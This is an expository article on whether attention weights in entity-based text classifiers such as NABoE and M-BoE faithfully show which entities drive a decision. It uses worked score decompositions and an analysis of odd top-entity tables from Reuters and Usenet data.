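# Attention weights as evidence of which entities a text classifier relies on

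## Text classifiers, entities and what an explanation must do

A text classifier is a program, such as a spam filter or a program that routes news stories by subject, that sorts documents into a fixed set of classes. R8, a common test collection, contains Reuters news stories in eight classes, including *crude* (crude oil), *grain*, *trade* and *acq* (corporate acquisitions). Some classifiers give each item in a document an attention weight, a number that sets how much the item counts in the average from which the program computes its answer. Suppose such a classifier files a story under *crude* and gives the largest attention weight to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. This example is realistic, since Yamada and Shindo (2019) found in *Neural Attentive Bag-of-Entities Model for Text Classification* that OPEC was among the five items that most often had the largest weight in *crude*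 stories.

The weight shows that the program multiplied OPEC's numbers by a larger factor than anything else's. It is much less safe to conclude that the story went under *crude* because of OPEC, since that causal claim implies something about what would have happened had OPEC been missing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give a close parallel from film reviews. Their classifier gave a hostile review a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and its attention weights picked out the word "waste". They write that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible. Whether that inference is justified has been in dispute since 2019.

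### From a document to a class

The programs in question first turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) arranged so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Yamada and Shindo use 300 numbers per word. The simplest classifier then averages the vectors of all the words into one document vector, $z$. For each class $c$ it also holds a vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes a class score

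$$s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c .$$

The dot means: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)} .$$

With scores of 2 for *crude*, 1 for *trade* and 0 for *ship*, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier labels the story *crude*. Training adjusts the vectors and constants until labelled examples get a high probability for the right class. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so an item that raises the *crude* and *trade* scores by the same amount doesn't help the classifier choose between them.

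Many words are ambiguous, which makes them awkward inputs. A model with one vector per word uses the same vector for "Apple" in a story about computers and in a recipe. Some researchers therefore represent a document by its entities, which are items with their own entries in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. An entity may be a named thing (OPEC) or a concept (interest rate). Apple Inc. and the fruit have separate entries, so they have separate vectors.

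The price is an extra step. Entity linking is the task of deciding which entry a name in a text refers to: a linker finds the names, lists the candidate entries for each and picks one. A useful statistic for the last step is commonness, the share of a name's links in Wikipedia that point to a given entity:

$$\text{commonness}(e \mid m) = \frac{\text{links with text } m \text{ that lead to } e}{\text{all links with text } m} .$$

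If 60 of every 100 links reading "Washington" led to the city, the city's commonness for that name would be 0.6. Commonness does not depend on the surrounding text, so linkers usually combine it with a measure of how well each candidate fits the document. Yamada and Shindo's model, NABoE, passes every reasonably common candidate to the attention step instead of choosing one.

Linkers do well on entities that texts mention often but much worse on rare ones, according to *Think Before You Link* (2026). One recent remedy for linking mistakes, in *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025), uses a fast conventional linker for easy names and a large language model only for ambiguous ones. If a linker has mistaken the apples in a recipe for Apple Inc., a large attention weight on Apple Inc. correctly reflects the classifier's input, even though the text doesn't mention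 the company.

### Attention

Plain averaging gives each of $T$ items the same weight, $1/T$; this is uniform attention. A learned attention mechanism replaces the equal weights with unequal ones. Take items with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. A scoring function $\phi$ first compares each vector with a query $q$, another vector, which may be a fixed part of the model or may come from a second text such as a question:

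$$a_t = \phi(h_t, q) .$$

Softmax turns these scores into weights, the weights produce an average, and the average goes to the classifier as before:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_{u} \exp(a_u)}, \qquad z = \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c .$$

The classifier applies softmax twice, once across the items in the document and once across the classes. The weights $\alpha_t$ are never negative and add up to 1, so each is a share of the total, and a share of 0.5 is unremarkable in a document with two entities.

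*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) points out that attention weights also cannot separate words that count for a class from words that count against it. It also describes an extreme case where the final layer cancels an item's vector, so that $w_c \cdot h_t = 0$. The item then adds nothing to the class score, whatever its weight, though that weight still leaves less for the other items.

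Attention comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead computed a new weighted average of the source positions for each output word. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, theirs scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for the older design. Their plots of the weights show that when the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area". They wrote that a weight reflects the "importance" of a source position, so the practice of reading weights as explanations dates from the paper that introduced attention.

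In translation, attention weights can be compared with the output of other programs that match source words to output words. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) made that comparison and warned that attention may produce alignments that fit neither the other program's output nor intuition. Classification lacks this check because the whole document has one label, and no correct alignment exists between a label such as *crude* and any particular word.

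The habit of reading attention weights as explanations still spread, which is understandable. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, note that the weights link the input to the rest of the network and that training tunes them for the task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a model that must answer "Where is Sandra?" from two short sentences and gives its largest weight to "garden", the place Sandra went to. Chaszczewicz calls "importance" in this sense abstract and ill-defined, even though the weight looks like an explanation. The practice continues in law, where *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention weights over the sentences of a court case to explain which statutes a model predicts. It also checks these explanations by deleting the sentences with the largest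 weights and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it reports what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and they show how much the two can differ. For example, a second program trained on human-written justifications could write a justification for each of a classifier's outputs. These would sound human even though nothing tied them to the classifier's computation.

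In their other example, a system highlights random content words in the input when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions as a result. The highlights would be useful and fairly plausible, but they would convey nothing about how the classifier reached any answer.

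An explanation can also look absurd but describe the classifier correctly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The explanation for one post singled out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no bearing on either subject. It is probably right about the classifier all the same. The method behind it is approximate, because it fits a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around a single document, but the training data support the result. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have rejected this one and missed the evidence that the classifier had learned something useless.

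Human judges cannot settle whether attention weights are faithful. Bibal and colleagues report an experiment in which people decided whether the three highest-weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, which suggests that top-weighted words can make a plausible explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using such judgments as evidence of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

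In some settings the mistake can do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of it, and call this possibly the worst case. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) explains that such an account can make biased or arbitrary patterns look like principled reasoning.

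Testing for faithfulness is harder than defining it. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, whose results can vary between tasks and models. A small attention classifier is somewhat different because researchers can write out every multiplication it performs. The difficulty is deciding which short summary of those multiplications counts as a reason. Any summary loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, for a given model and task or even a given region of inputs.

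### Two other measures of importance

Two measures serve most often as a comparison for attention weights. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when one input item is removed. Write $x$ for the document, $x_{-t}$ for the document without item $t$, and $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$. Then

$$\text{LOO}_t = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{-t}) .$$

A positive value means the item supported the class. If removing the item changes the predicted class, the result is a decision flip.

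A little algebra shows how a large attention weight and a small leave-one-out importance can go together. Consider the simplest attention classifier, in which removing one item leaves the vectors and the raw attention scores $a_u$ of the others as they were. Let $u_t = w_c \cdot h_t$ be the score that item $t$ gives to class $c$ by itself, and let $r_t$ be the score that the remaining items give it once their weights again add up to 1. Removing item $t$ then lowers the class score by

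$$\alpha_t \,(u_t - r_t) .$$

Suppose OPEC has an attention weight of 0.5 in two stories and scores 3 for *crude* in both. If the rest of the first story is about tankers and barrel prices and also scores 3, deleting OPEC changes nothing. Deleting it from the second story, where the rest scores only 1, lowers the *crude* score by one point.

Gradient importance is how fast the output changes for a very small change in one input item. With $e_t$ for the item's embedding and $f$ for the output, it starts from

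$$\nabla_{e_t} f(x) ,$$

a vector with one rate of change for each number in the embedding. To get a single figure for the item, researchers take the mean of these rates, or the sum of their sizes, or the vector's length, or the dot product $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f(x)$, known as gradient times input. The choice matters. Lopardo and colleagues note that the sum of sizes and the length can never be negative, and so share attention's blindness to direction, while gradient times input can show that a word counts against a class.

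Neither measure shows exactly what a model relies on. Deleting a word can leave a text unlike anything in the training data. A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. When the classifier is almost certain, such changes hardly move the probability, even if removing the word outright would flip the decision. Jain and Wallace concede that the two measures are not enough by themselves to interpret a network, but they argue for using them because each has a known meaning, which an attention weight lacks.

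### Three questions about the OPEC story

Discussions of attention tend to mix up three questions: whether attention makes the classifier more accurate, whether the items with large weights look sensible, and whether those items caused the decision.

Comparing the model with a version restricted to uniform attention shows whether learned attention improves accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, treat this as a test to pass before any other: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". But a gain in accuracy is measured over a whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the model relied on OPEC in one story. The gain may come largely from small weights, as when the fruit gets almost no weight in a story about computers, while a dozen other entities jointly determine the decision.

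A person can judge whether the items look sensible without running the model. Anyone asked to name five things connected with crude oil might list OPEC, so its appearance under *crude* is weak evidence about what the classifier does. However, an item that nobody would have guessed can be a useful warning.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ask whether large weights on certain items "lead the model to make its prediction", and they judged that earlier work had left this largely unanswered. Yamada and Shindo make a causal claim of this kind when they write that attention lets people inspect the few entities that "strongly affect the classification decisions". Their main support is that attention raises accuracy and that the top entities are relevant to their classes. One of their model's errors is more relevant evidence. The model filed an *acq* story about two oil companies, ExxonMobil and ZENEX, under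 *crude*, which suggests that the company names outweighed the rest of the text. Testing that would require removing the two names and running the classifier again, and the same goes for OPEC.

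## How an entity-attention classifier reaches its decision

NABoE is small enough that a reader could check one of its decisions with a calculator. The program turns a document into a list of entities, gives each one a weight, averages their vectors using those weights, and passes the average to a linear classifier. The list is made before any attention weights are computed, and how the program makes it partly determines what a large weight can mean.

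### From names to candidate entities

Yamada and Shindo began with a dictionary of names taken from the links between Wikipedia articles. Each link pairs its visible text with the article it points to. The dictionary collects these pairs, so "Washington" leads to both the city and George Washington. They used the September 2018 version of Wikipedia, which had about 7.3 million entities.

Two cut-offs keep the dictionary to a workable size. The first removes names with a link probability below 1%, meaning that fewer than 1% of their occurrences in Wikipedia are links. The second removes any candidate whose commonness for that name is below 3%. The finished dictionary has 18.8 million names with an average of 1.14 candidates each, so at least 86% of the names must have a single candidate. This percentage counts rare and everyday names equally.

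The program looks up every word and phrase of a document in the dictionary, ignoring capitalization. Where names overlap, it keeps the earliest and longest. It then lists every entity that each remaining name could refer to, so a story containing "Apple" gets both the company and the fruit.

Yamada and Shindo kept every candidate entity for each name, rather than picking one, for two reasons. Entity linkers make mistakes, and even a correctly linked entity may have little to do with the document's subject. The attention step therefore has to give little weight both to wrong candidates and to correct but irrelevant ones.

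A tiny weight may mean only that the entity was the wrong match for a name in the story. An entity missing from the dictionary gets no weight, however much the story is about it. The program builds the list name by name, so an entity that the story names five times should appear five times, each with its own weight. Its share of the average is then the sum of those five weights.

### Two features and two parameters

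To tell whether a candidate fits the document, NABoE needs a summary of the document. It uses the plain average of the $N$ word vectors:

$$z_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_{w_j} .$$

Comparing an entity's vector with this average makes sense because words and entities share one 300-dimensional space. The starting vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, a tool that jointly learns vectors for words and entities and places similar ones close together. Training on the labelled documents then adjusts these vectors.

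For each candidate the program computes the cosine of the angle between its vector $v_i$ and $z_{\text{word}}$, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It also looks up the candidate's commonness, $p_i$. A raw score combines the two features:

$$a_i = \theta_1 \cos(v_i, z_{\text{word}}) + \theta_2\, p_i + b_a .$$

Softmax then turns the raw scores of all $K$ candidates into the weights $\alpha_i$. The bias $b_a$ has no effect on these weights because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(b_a)$, which cancels.

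That leaves two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, for the whole attention step. NABoE has no parameter that sets OPEC's weight, and none that ties attention to the class *crude*. Training can raise OPEC's weight in oil stories only by changing $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which affects every entity, or by moving the vectors of OPEC and of the words that appear with it. If both parameters are positive, a large weight means the entity's vector is close to the average word vector, the name usually refers to this entity, or both. Roughly, the entity is on topic, unambiguous, or both, and Yamada and Shindo designed the features to capture these properties.

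An entity that is on topic often helps to separate classes, but not always. In R8, the class *interest* covers stories about interest rates, and the class *money-fx* covers stories about currencies and money markets. Interest rates are on topic in both, so they may not help to tell the two classes apart.

The size of a weight also depends on its competitors. Under softmax, the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their raw scores:

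$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_k} = \exp(a_i - a_k) .$$

When two candidates' scores differ by 0.2, the larger weight is 1.22 times the smaller, and a difference of 3 raises that ratio to 20. Adding candidates shrinks every existing weight but doesn't change the ratios between them, provided $z_{\text{word}}$ stays the same.

Training may still give higher weights to entities that matter for the classes. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) analyses how each training step changes a word's raw attention score in a simple two-class model, where word vectors go straight into the attention step and a learned vector serves as the query. Words that occur mostly in one class tend to end up with higher scores than words that occur evenly in both. Experiments on film reviews and newsgroup posts showed this pattern, but it depended on a constant that divides the raw scores.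 On a set of short film-review sentences, the pattern appeared with the constant at 10. At 100, words typical of positive reviews scored below neutral words, while accuracy hardly changed (82.2% against 81.2%).

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) similarly proves that, in a one-layer attention model with a linear classifier, trained attention selects words that correlate with the labels. These results make it less surprising that NABoE's top entities look relevant, though they do not cover attention based on cosine and commonness. They also do not show which class a highly weighted word supports, since attention can favour words typical of either class.

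Sun and Lu found exceptions as well. In the three-word review "is this progress", the neutral word "progress" got the largest weight. All three words had negative raw scores, but the score for "progress" was the least negative, and softmax weights always sum to 1.

### Splitting the class score

The weights produce an average of the entity vectors, $z_{\text{entity}}$, from which a logistic regression computes each class score, $s_c = w_c \cdot z_{\text{entity}} + b_c$. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the class score splits exactly into one term per entity and a constant:

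$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \,(w_c \cdot v_i) + b_c .$$

The term $\alpha_i (w_c \cdot v_i)$ is the entity's contribution to class $c$, which is the attention weight times the entity vector's score for the class. Sun and Lu use the same product for two classes and call the second factor a word's polarity score.

Each entity has a single attention weight $\alpha_i$, which the program uses in computing the score for every class. In an oil story, for example, OPEC has the same weight in the scores for *crude*, *grain* and *trade*. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of $w_c \cdot v_i$ determines whether an entity raises or lowers the score for class $c$. The most heavily weighted entity may therefore favour a class that the program rejected, or none.

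Contributions to a single class can themselves mislead. Suppose someone adds the same vector $u$ to $w_c$ for every class. Every class score then rises by $u \cdot z_{\text{entity}}$, so all the probabilities stay as they were, and the new program makes exactly the same decisions as the old one. Yet every entity's contribution to *crude* may have changed, perhaps even in sign. Comparing two classes, $c$ and $k$, avoids this problem:

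$$s_c - s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \,(w_c - w_k) \cdot v_i + (b_c - b_k) .$$

Here $u$ drops out. The entity's own margin for $c$ over $k$ is $(w_c - w_k) \cdot v_i$. A positive margin favours $c$, and a negative one favours $k$. So the most informative question about this model is usually why it predicted one class rather than a particular rival.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented news story with three candidates, Interest rate, Exchange rate and Bank (geography). The last means the edge of a river, a wrong reading of the word "bank" whose commonness is just high enough to pass the 3% cut-off. A real story would have many more candidates, including the financial kind of bank. The attention parameters are 4 for cosine and 2 for commonness, and the constants $b_c$ are equal for the two classes. In the last two columns of the table, positive numbers favour *interest*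 over *money-fx*.

| Entity | Cosine | Commonness | Raw score | Weight | Own margin | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 0.542 | +0.2 | +0.11 |
| Exchange rate | 0.55 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 0.444 | −2.0 | −0.89 |
| Bank (geography) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |

The raw score of Interest rate is 4 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.90 = 4.2, and softmax turns the three scores into the weights shown. The contributions add up to −0.78, so the classifier picks *money-fx*. If the other six classes have much lower scores, the probability of *money-fx* is about 0.69, against 0.31 for *interest*.

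Exchange rate accounts for the program's decision to file the story under *money-fx*, even though Interest rate has the largest weight. Interest rate slightly favours the losing class. Exchange rate has a little less weight, but its own margin is ten times as large. Interest rate would need more than ten times the weight of Exchange rate to change the answer, and it has only 1.22 times as much. Anyone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the program chose *money-fx* because of interest rates.

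The weights are still useful in this example because they almost entirely remove the riverbank from the average, which is the part of entity linking that attention handles in NABoE. They don't separate the two relevant entities, because both are on topic and have unambiguous names.

Yamada and Shindo examined 50 of the model's errors and found that 13 were mix-ups between *interest* and *money-fx*, the two classes confused in the example. In one case the model classified a *money-fx* story as *interest*, and they noted that the entity Interest rate occurred several times in the story. The formula shows how repetition could cause this error. If the invented list held nine copies of Interest rate and nothing else changed, their small positive contributions would together outweigh Exchange rate, and the model would choose *interest*.

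Trained networks sometimes also put their largest weight on items that count against their answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed or masked the most heavily weighted item in each input. Removing an item that supports the network's answer should lower confidence in that answer, but confidence rose in 28% of cases on AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes, and in 31% on Yelp reviews.

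They then multiplied each attention weight by the rate at which the output changes with that weight, and the failure rates dropped to 3% and 2%. The split of the class score suggests why this works. In NABoE, $s_c$ changes with $\alpha_i$ at the rate $w_c \cdot v_i$ when the other weights are held fixed. Multiplying this rate by $\alpha_i$ gives the contribution, which can be negative, unlike the attention weight.

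In testing plain attention, Liu and colleagues counted any rise in confidence, however small, as a failure, so an item with almost no effect could fail by chance. Across all their networks other than transformers, random weights failed an average of 42.5% of the time and attention weights 30.9%, so attention did better than chance, but not much better. Unlike NABoE, most of these networks also mix neighbouring words into each vector before attention, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to NABoE.

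### When the text has its own route to the classifier

In the version described so far, which Yamada and Shindo call NABoE-entity, the classifier receives only the average of the entities. The other words still have some influence because they determine $z_{\text{word}}$, which is used to compute the attention weights. Changing a word that names no entity can therefore change every entity's contribution. The split into entity contributions is exact for a given document and its attention weights, but it does not show how those weights arose.

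NABoE-full adds the word average to the entity average before classification. The class score becomes

$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \,(w_c \cdot v_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_c \cdot v_{w_j} + b_c .$$

In NABoE-full, the attention weights still add up to 1, but they cover only the entities. Each of the $N$ words has an equal weight of $1/N$. "OPEC" can count both as a word and as an entity, so a reader who sees only the entity weights misses part of its effect. The word term is easy to split, since each word contributes $(w_c \cdot v_{w_j})/N$. An explanation of a NABoE-full decision could therefore list words and entities together in order of contribution.

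NABoE-full was more accurate than NABoE-entity, scoring 97.1% against 96.2% on R8 and 86.8% against 86.3% on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups. But the published lists of top entities, including the one with OPEC, come from NABoE-entity, whose classifier has no separate word term. The attention weights in NABoE-full may differ because training adjusted them together with a word term.

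These accuracies were records in 2019 and no longer are, but researchers still use both collections. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) reports results on R8. On 20 Newsgroups, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, found that a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 barely beat a linear classifier based on word counts, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90.4 and 89.8. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, removed the posts' headers and footers, which makes the task harder, and got 76.3% accuracy from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and 71.2% from naive Bayes, a much older word-count method. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), recent work on classification with large language models has largely overlooked 20 Newsgroups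 because its class names are not descriptive.

The text can influence the decision much more strongly in M-BoE, the successor to NABoE. Nishikawa, Yamada and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *A Multilingual Bag-of-Entities Model for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Text Classification* because they wanted a classifier that could learn from English documents and then work in other languages. M-BoE finds candidate entities with a dictionary of Wikipedia names, as NABoE does, and converts them into entries in Wikidata, a companion database. Wikidata gives Apple Inc. the same identifier, Q312, in every language, so the entity can have one vector for all languages.

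M-BoE replaces the word average with a vector $h$ from a multilingual language model, a transformer network that has already learned from text in about 100 languages. This one vector of 768 numbers represents the whole document. It serves as the point of comparison for attention and also goes directly to the classifier:

$$a_i = \theta_1 \cos(v_i, h) + \theta_2\, p_i, \qquad s_c = w_c \cdot h + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \,(w_c \cdot v_i) + b_c .$$

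This formula has no bias in the raw score, which makes no difference because the bias would cancel. The term $w_c \cdot h$ is the important change. It does not split into one simple piece per word, as the word average in NABoE-full does, because the language model has combined the words, including the entities' names, through many layers of computation. OPEC can therefore affect the decision through its own vector, through $h$ directly, and through the effect of $h$ on all the weights. Its attention weight measures only its share of the entity average, so an entity with a weight near zero could still matter a great deal.

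The language model can support most decisions without entities. In a test on news stories in four classes, Nishikawa and colleagues found that the stronger of their two language models averaged 80.2% accuracy over seven languages other than English when used alone, and 82.2% as part of M-BoE. These figures do not show how much the combined model relies on $h$ and how much on the entities. For a particular story, this requires comparing the size of $w_c \cdot h$ with that of the entity sum, again for one class against a rival.

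How high an attention weight is depends on how many entities share the attention. M-BoE's dictionary found an average of 106 entities in each English training document, while a commercial entity linker found 20. Uniform attention would give each entity a weight of about 0.009 with the dictionary and 0.05 with the linker. A weight of 0.05 would therefore be average with the linker but more than five times the average with the dictionary.

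### A separate set of weights for each class

Some classifiers use label-wise attention, which gives each class its own attention weights. This design became prominent in medical coding, where a program reads the notes from a hospital stay and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) worked with 8,922 possible codes and hospital records that had about 16 codes each. A passage that supports one code may be irrelevant to another, so they avoided using a single average of the text for every code.

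In label-wise attention each class $c$ has its own query $q_c$, and therefore its own weights and its own document vector. Applied to entities, the formulas would be

$$\alpha_{c,i} = \frac{\exp(q_c \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(q_c \cdot v_k)}, \qquad z_c = \sum_{i} \alpha_{c,i}\, v_i, \qquad s_c = \sum_{i} \alpha_{c,i}\,(w_c \cdot v_i) + b_c .$$

The weights now form a table with one row per class, and each row adds up to 1. For a hospital record of average length (about 1,485 words), the model of Mullenbach and colleagues computes about 13 million weights. NABoE and M-BoE compute only one row. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, consider a single document vector suitable when each document has one label, as in R8, but not when a document may have many.

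With separate rows, a weight measures only how much an item counts toward the score for one particular class. In an extension of the invented example, Interest rate by itself scores 3.0 for *interest* and 2.8 for *money-fx*, while Exchange rate scores 1.0 and 3.0. The own margins are the same as before. The *interest* row puts 0.80 on Interest rate and 0.15 on Exchange rate, and the *money-fx* row puts 0.30 and 0.65 on them. The remaining 0.05 in each row goes to the riverbank, which scores zero.

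The score for *interest* is then 0.80 × 3.0 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 2.55, and the score for *money-fx* is 0.30 × 2.8 + 0.65 × 3.0 = 2.79. The program still answers *money-fx*, but the largest weight in the winning row now belongs to Exchange rate, so the weights point to the right entity. Because each entity has a separate weight for each class, the attention step now helps to separate the classes, but an entity's effect on the choice is no longer a single weight multiplied by its margin. It is the difference between the entity's contributions to the two scores. For Interest rate, this is 2.40 − 0.84 = 1.56 in favour of *interest*, compared with 0.11 with shared weights.

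Label-wise attention weights still have no sign. A phrase such as "no evidence of pneumonia" could get the largest weight in the row for pneumonia and sharply lower the probability of that code. The weight would correctly mark the phrase as important, but a reader who took every highlighted phrase as support for the code would misread its effect. As in NABoE, multiplying the weight by the score that the item's own vector gives to the class solves this.

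Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to assess the passages with the largest weights. For 100 predicted codes, the physician saw passages chosen by four methods and marked those that adequately explained the code. Attention produced 46 informative passages and 22 highly informative ones. A method that looked for words resembling the official description of the code produced 48 and 20. The test favored this second method by leaving out cases where it found no matching words. But the method did not use the classifier, so its success is not evidence of how the classifier works. The physician's ratings are evidence that the passages chosen by attention are plausible explanations. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) grants that the weights give some insight into a network with over six million parameters, but notes the dispute about whether such explanations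 are faithful.

Later models keep one row per class but change what the weights apply to. Vu and colleagues apply them to the output of a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, because they wanted to connect passages that lie far apart. For example, the code for a personal history of prostate cancer may depend on the heading "past medical history" and on the words "prostate cancer" much further down. *Combining Language and Topic Models for Hierarchical Text Classification* (du Toit and Dunaiski, 2025) uses label-wise attention on collections with between 103 and 166 classes, but its weights apply to the outputs of filters that each scan the whole text for a pattern. A large weight in this model identifies a filter, and finding which words, if any, the filter responded to takes further work.

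## Tables of the most attended entities for each class

Attention weights for a single story give little idea of a classifier's habits, so researchers often combine them over many documents. Yamada and Shindo did this for NABoE-entity, in which the classifier receives only the entity average. In the test documents of each class, they counted how many times each entity had the highest attention weight, and they listed the five most frequent entities for that class. The test sets contain 7,532 posts from 20 Newsgroups and 2,189 stories from R8. These are 14 of the 28 rows:

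| Collection | Class | Most frequent top entities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | sci.crypt | Cryptography, Algorithm, Escrow, Considered harmful, Encryption |
| 20 Newsgroups | comp.graphics | Algorithm, Ray tracing (graphics), Framebuffer, Image file formats, TIFF |
| 20 Newsgroups | sci.med | Infection, Antibiotics, Kirlian photography, Allergy, Kirlian |
| 20 Newsgroups | alt.atheism | Christian ethics, Atheism, Moral agency, Gregg Jaeger, Fred Rice |
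| 20 Newsgroups | soc.religion.christian | Rutgers University, Geneva, Byler, Immaculate Conception, Original sin |
| 20 Newsgroups | rec.motorcycles | United States Department of Defense, Motorcycle, ZX8302, Honda motorcycles, Pillion, Hawk GT |
| 20 Newsgroups | talk.politics.guns | Ranch, BD's Mongolian Grill, Firearm, Second Amendment (US), Feustel |
| R8 | crude | Petroleum, West Texas Intermediate, Price of oil, OPEC, Oil platform |
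| R8 | money-fx | Exchange rate, Currency, Money market, Foreign exchange market, Monetary policy |
| R8 | interest | Interest rate, Prime rate, Repurchase agreement, Balance of trade, Money market |
| R8 | trade | Balance of trade, Export, International trade, Economic sanctions, Import |
| R8 | acq | Common stock, Tender offer, Privately held company, Preferred stock, Shares outstanding |
| R8 | earn | QTR, Dividend, Stock split, Net profit, Income fund |
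| R8 | grain | Grain, Tonne, Price support, Oil reserves, United States Senate |

The published row for *rec.motorcycles* has six entities, perhaps because of a tie.

Yamada and Shindo conclude from the table that attention selected entities highly relevant to each class and overcame the ambiguity of names. They relied on their own reading, without outside judges. Most of the R8 rows support their conclusion, but several of the 20 Newsgroups rows don't.

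The table gives no counts, so the fifth entity in a row may have received the most attention in dozens of documents or in only two. This matters most for *grain*, the smallest class in R8, which has 51 stories across the training and test sets. Only about 10 to 15 of these are test stories, so the fifth entity in the row can have received the most attention in at most three. Oil reserves and United States Senate could easily be in the row by chance.

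### Where the odd entities come from

The 20 Newsgroups posts date from the early 1990s and come from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Yamada and Shindo do not mention removing headers, signatures or quoted lines, and these parts probably explain many of the strange entries in the table.

Two of the five entities under *alt.atheism* are personal names. A copy of the collection on Hugging Face shows that people named Gregg Jaeger and Fred Rice posted in the group. Their names appear beside their own posts and in other people's replies, which open by naming the person they quote, so an active poster's name can appear in many documents.

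Whether NABoE linked these names correctly can only be inferred. Jaeger posted from the physics department of Boston University, and the Gregg Jaeger in Wikipedia is a physicist at that university, so this link is probably right. Rice posted from Monash University in Australia. A Fred Rice in Wikipedia ran the Chicago police in the 1980s, and if the dictionary mapped the name to him, the link is wrong.

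Under *soc.religion.christian*, Rutgers University and Geneva probably both come from an email address. Charles Hedrick moderated the group for many years from Rutgers, on a computer named "geneva". If they do come from the address, Geneva is more misleading than Rutgers, because John Calvin preached in that city and a reader could assume it is relevant to Christianity. Byler is most likely another poster's surname, since a post in the collection on Hugging Face quotes a D. Andrew Byler.

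The Department of Defense appears under *rec.motorcycles* because "DoD" in that group stood for Denizens of Doom, a joke that Landers, in *Motorcycling Home Page*, calls a "ridiculous" non-club. Landers gives a membership number, DoD #0051, next to the name. Another member, Bundalo, in *moto page*, has the number DOOM and admits that it is silly. Members who signed their posts this way would have put "DoD" into messages about any aspect of motorcycling. NABoE presumably matched these letters to the Department of Defense, since it is hard to think of another explanation.

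BD's Mongolian Grill, a restaurant chain, is a less certain case. It probably comes from mentions of the Branch Davidians, the religious group led by David Koresh. A Department of Justice review describes the 51-day stand-off at the group's compound near Waco, Texas, which ended in a fire on April 19, 1993. The collection covers the same weeks, and one post on Hugging Face, dated April 16, 1993, discusses reports that Koresh would soon give himself up. If posters in *talk.politics.guns* shortened the group's name to "BD's", the dictionary would have matched it to the restaurant chain. The dates and initials are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

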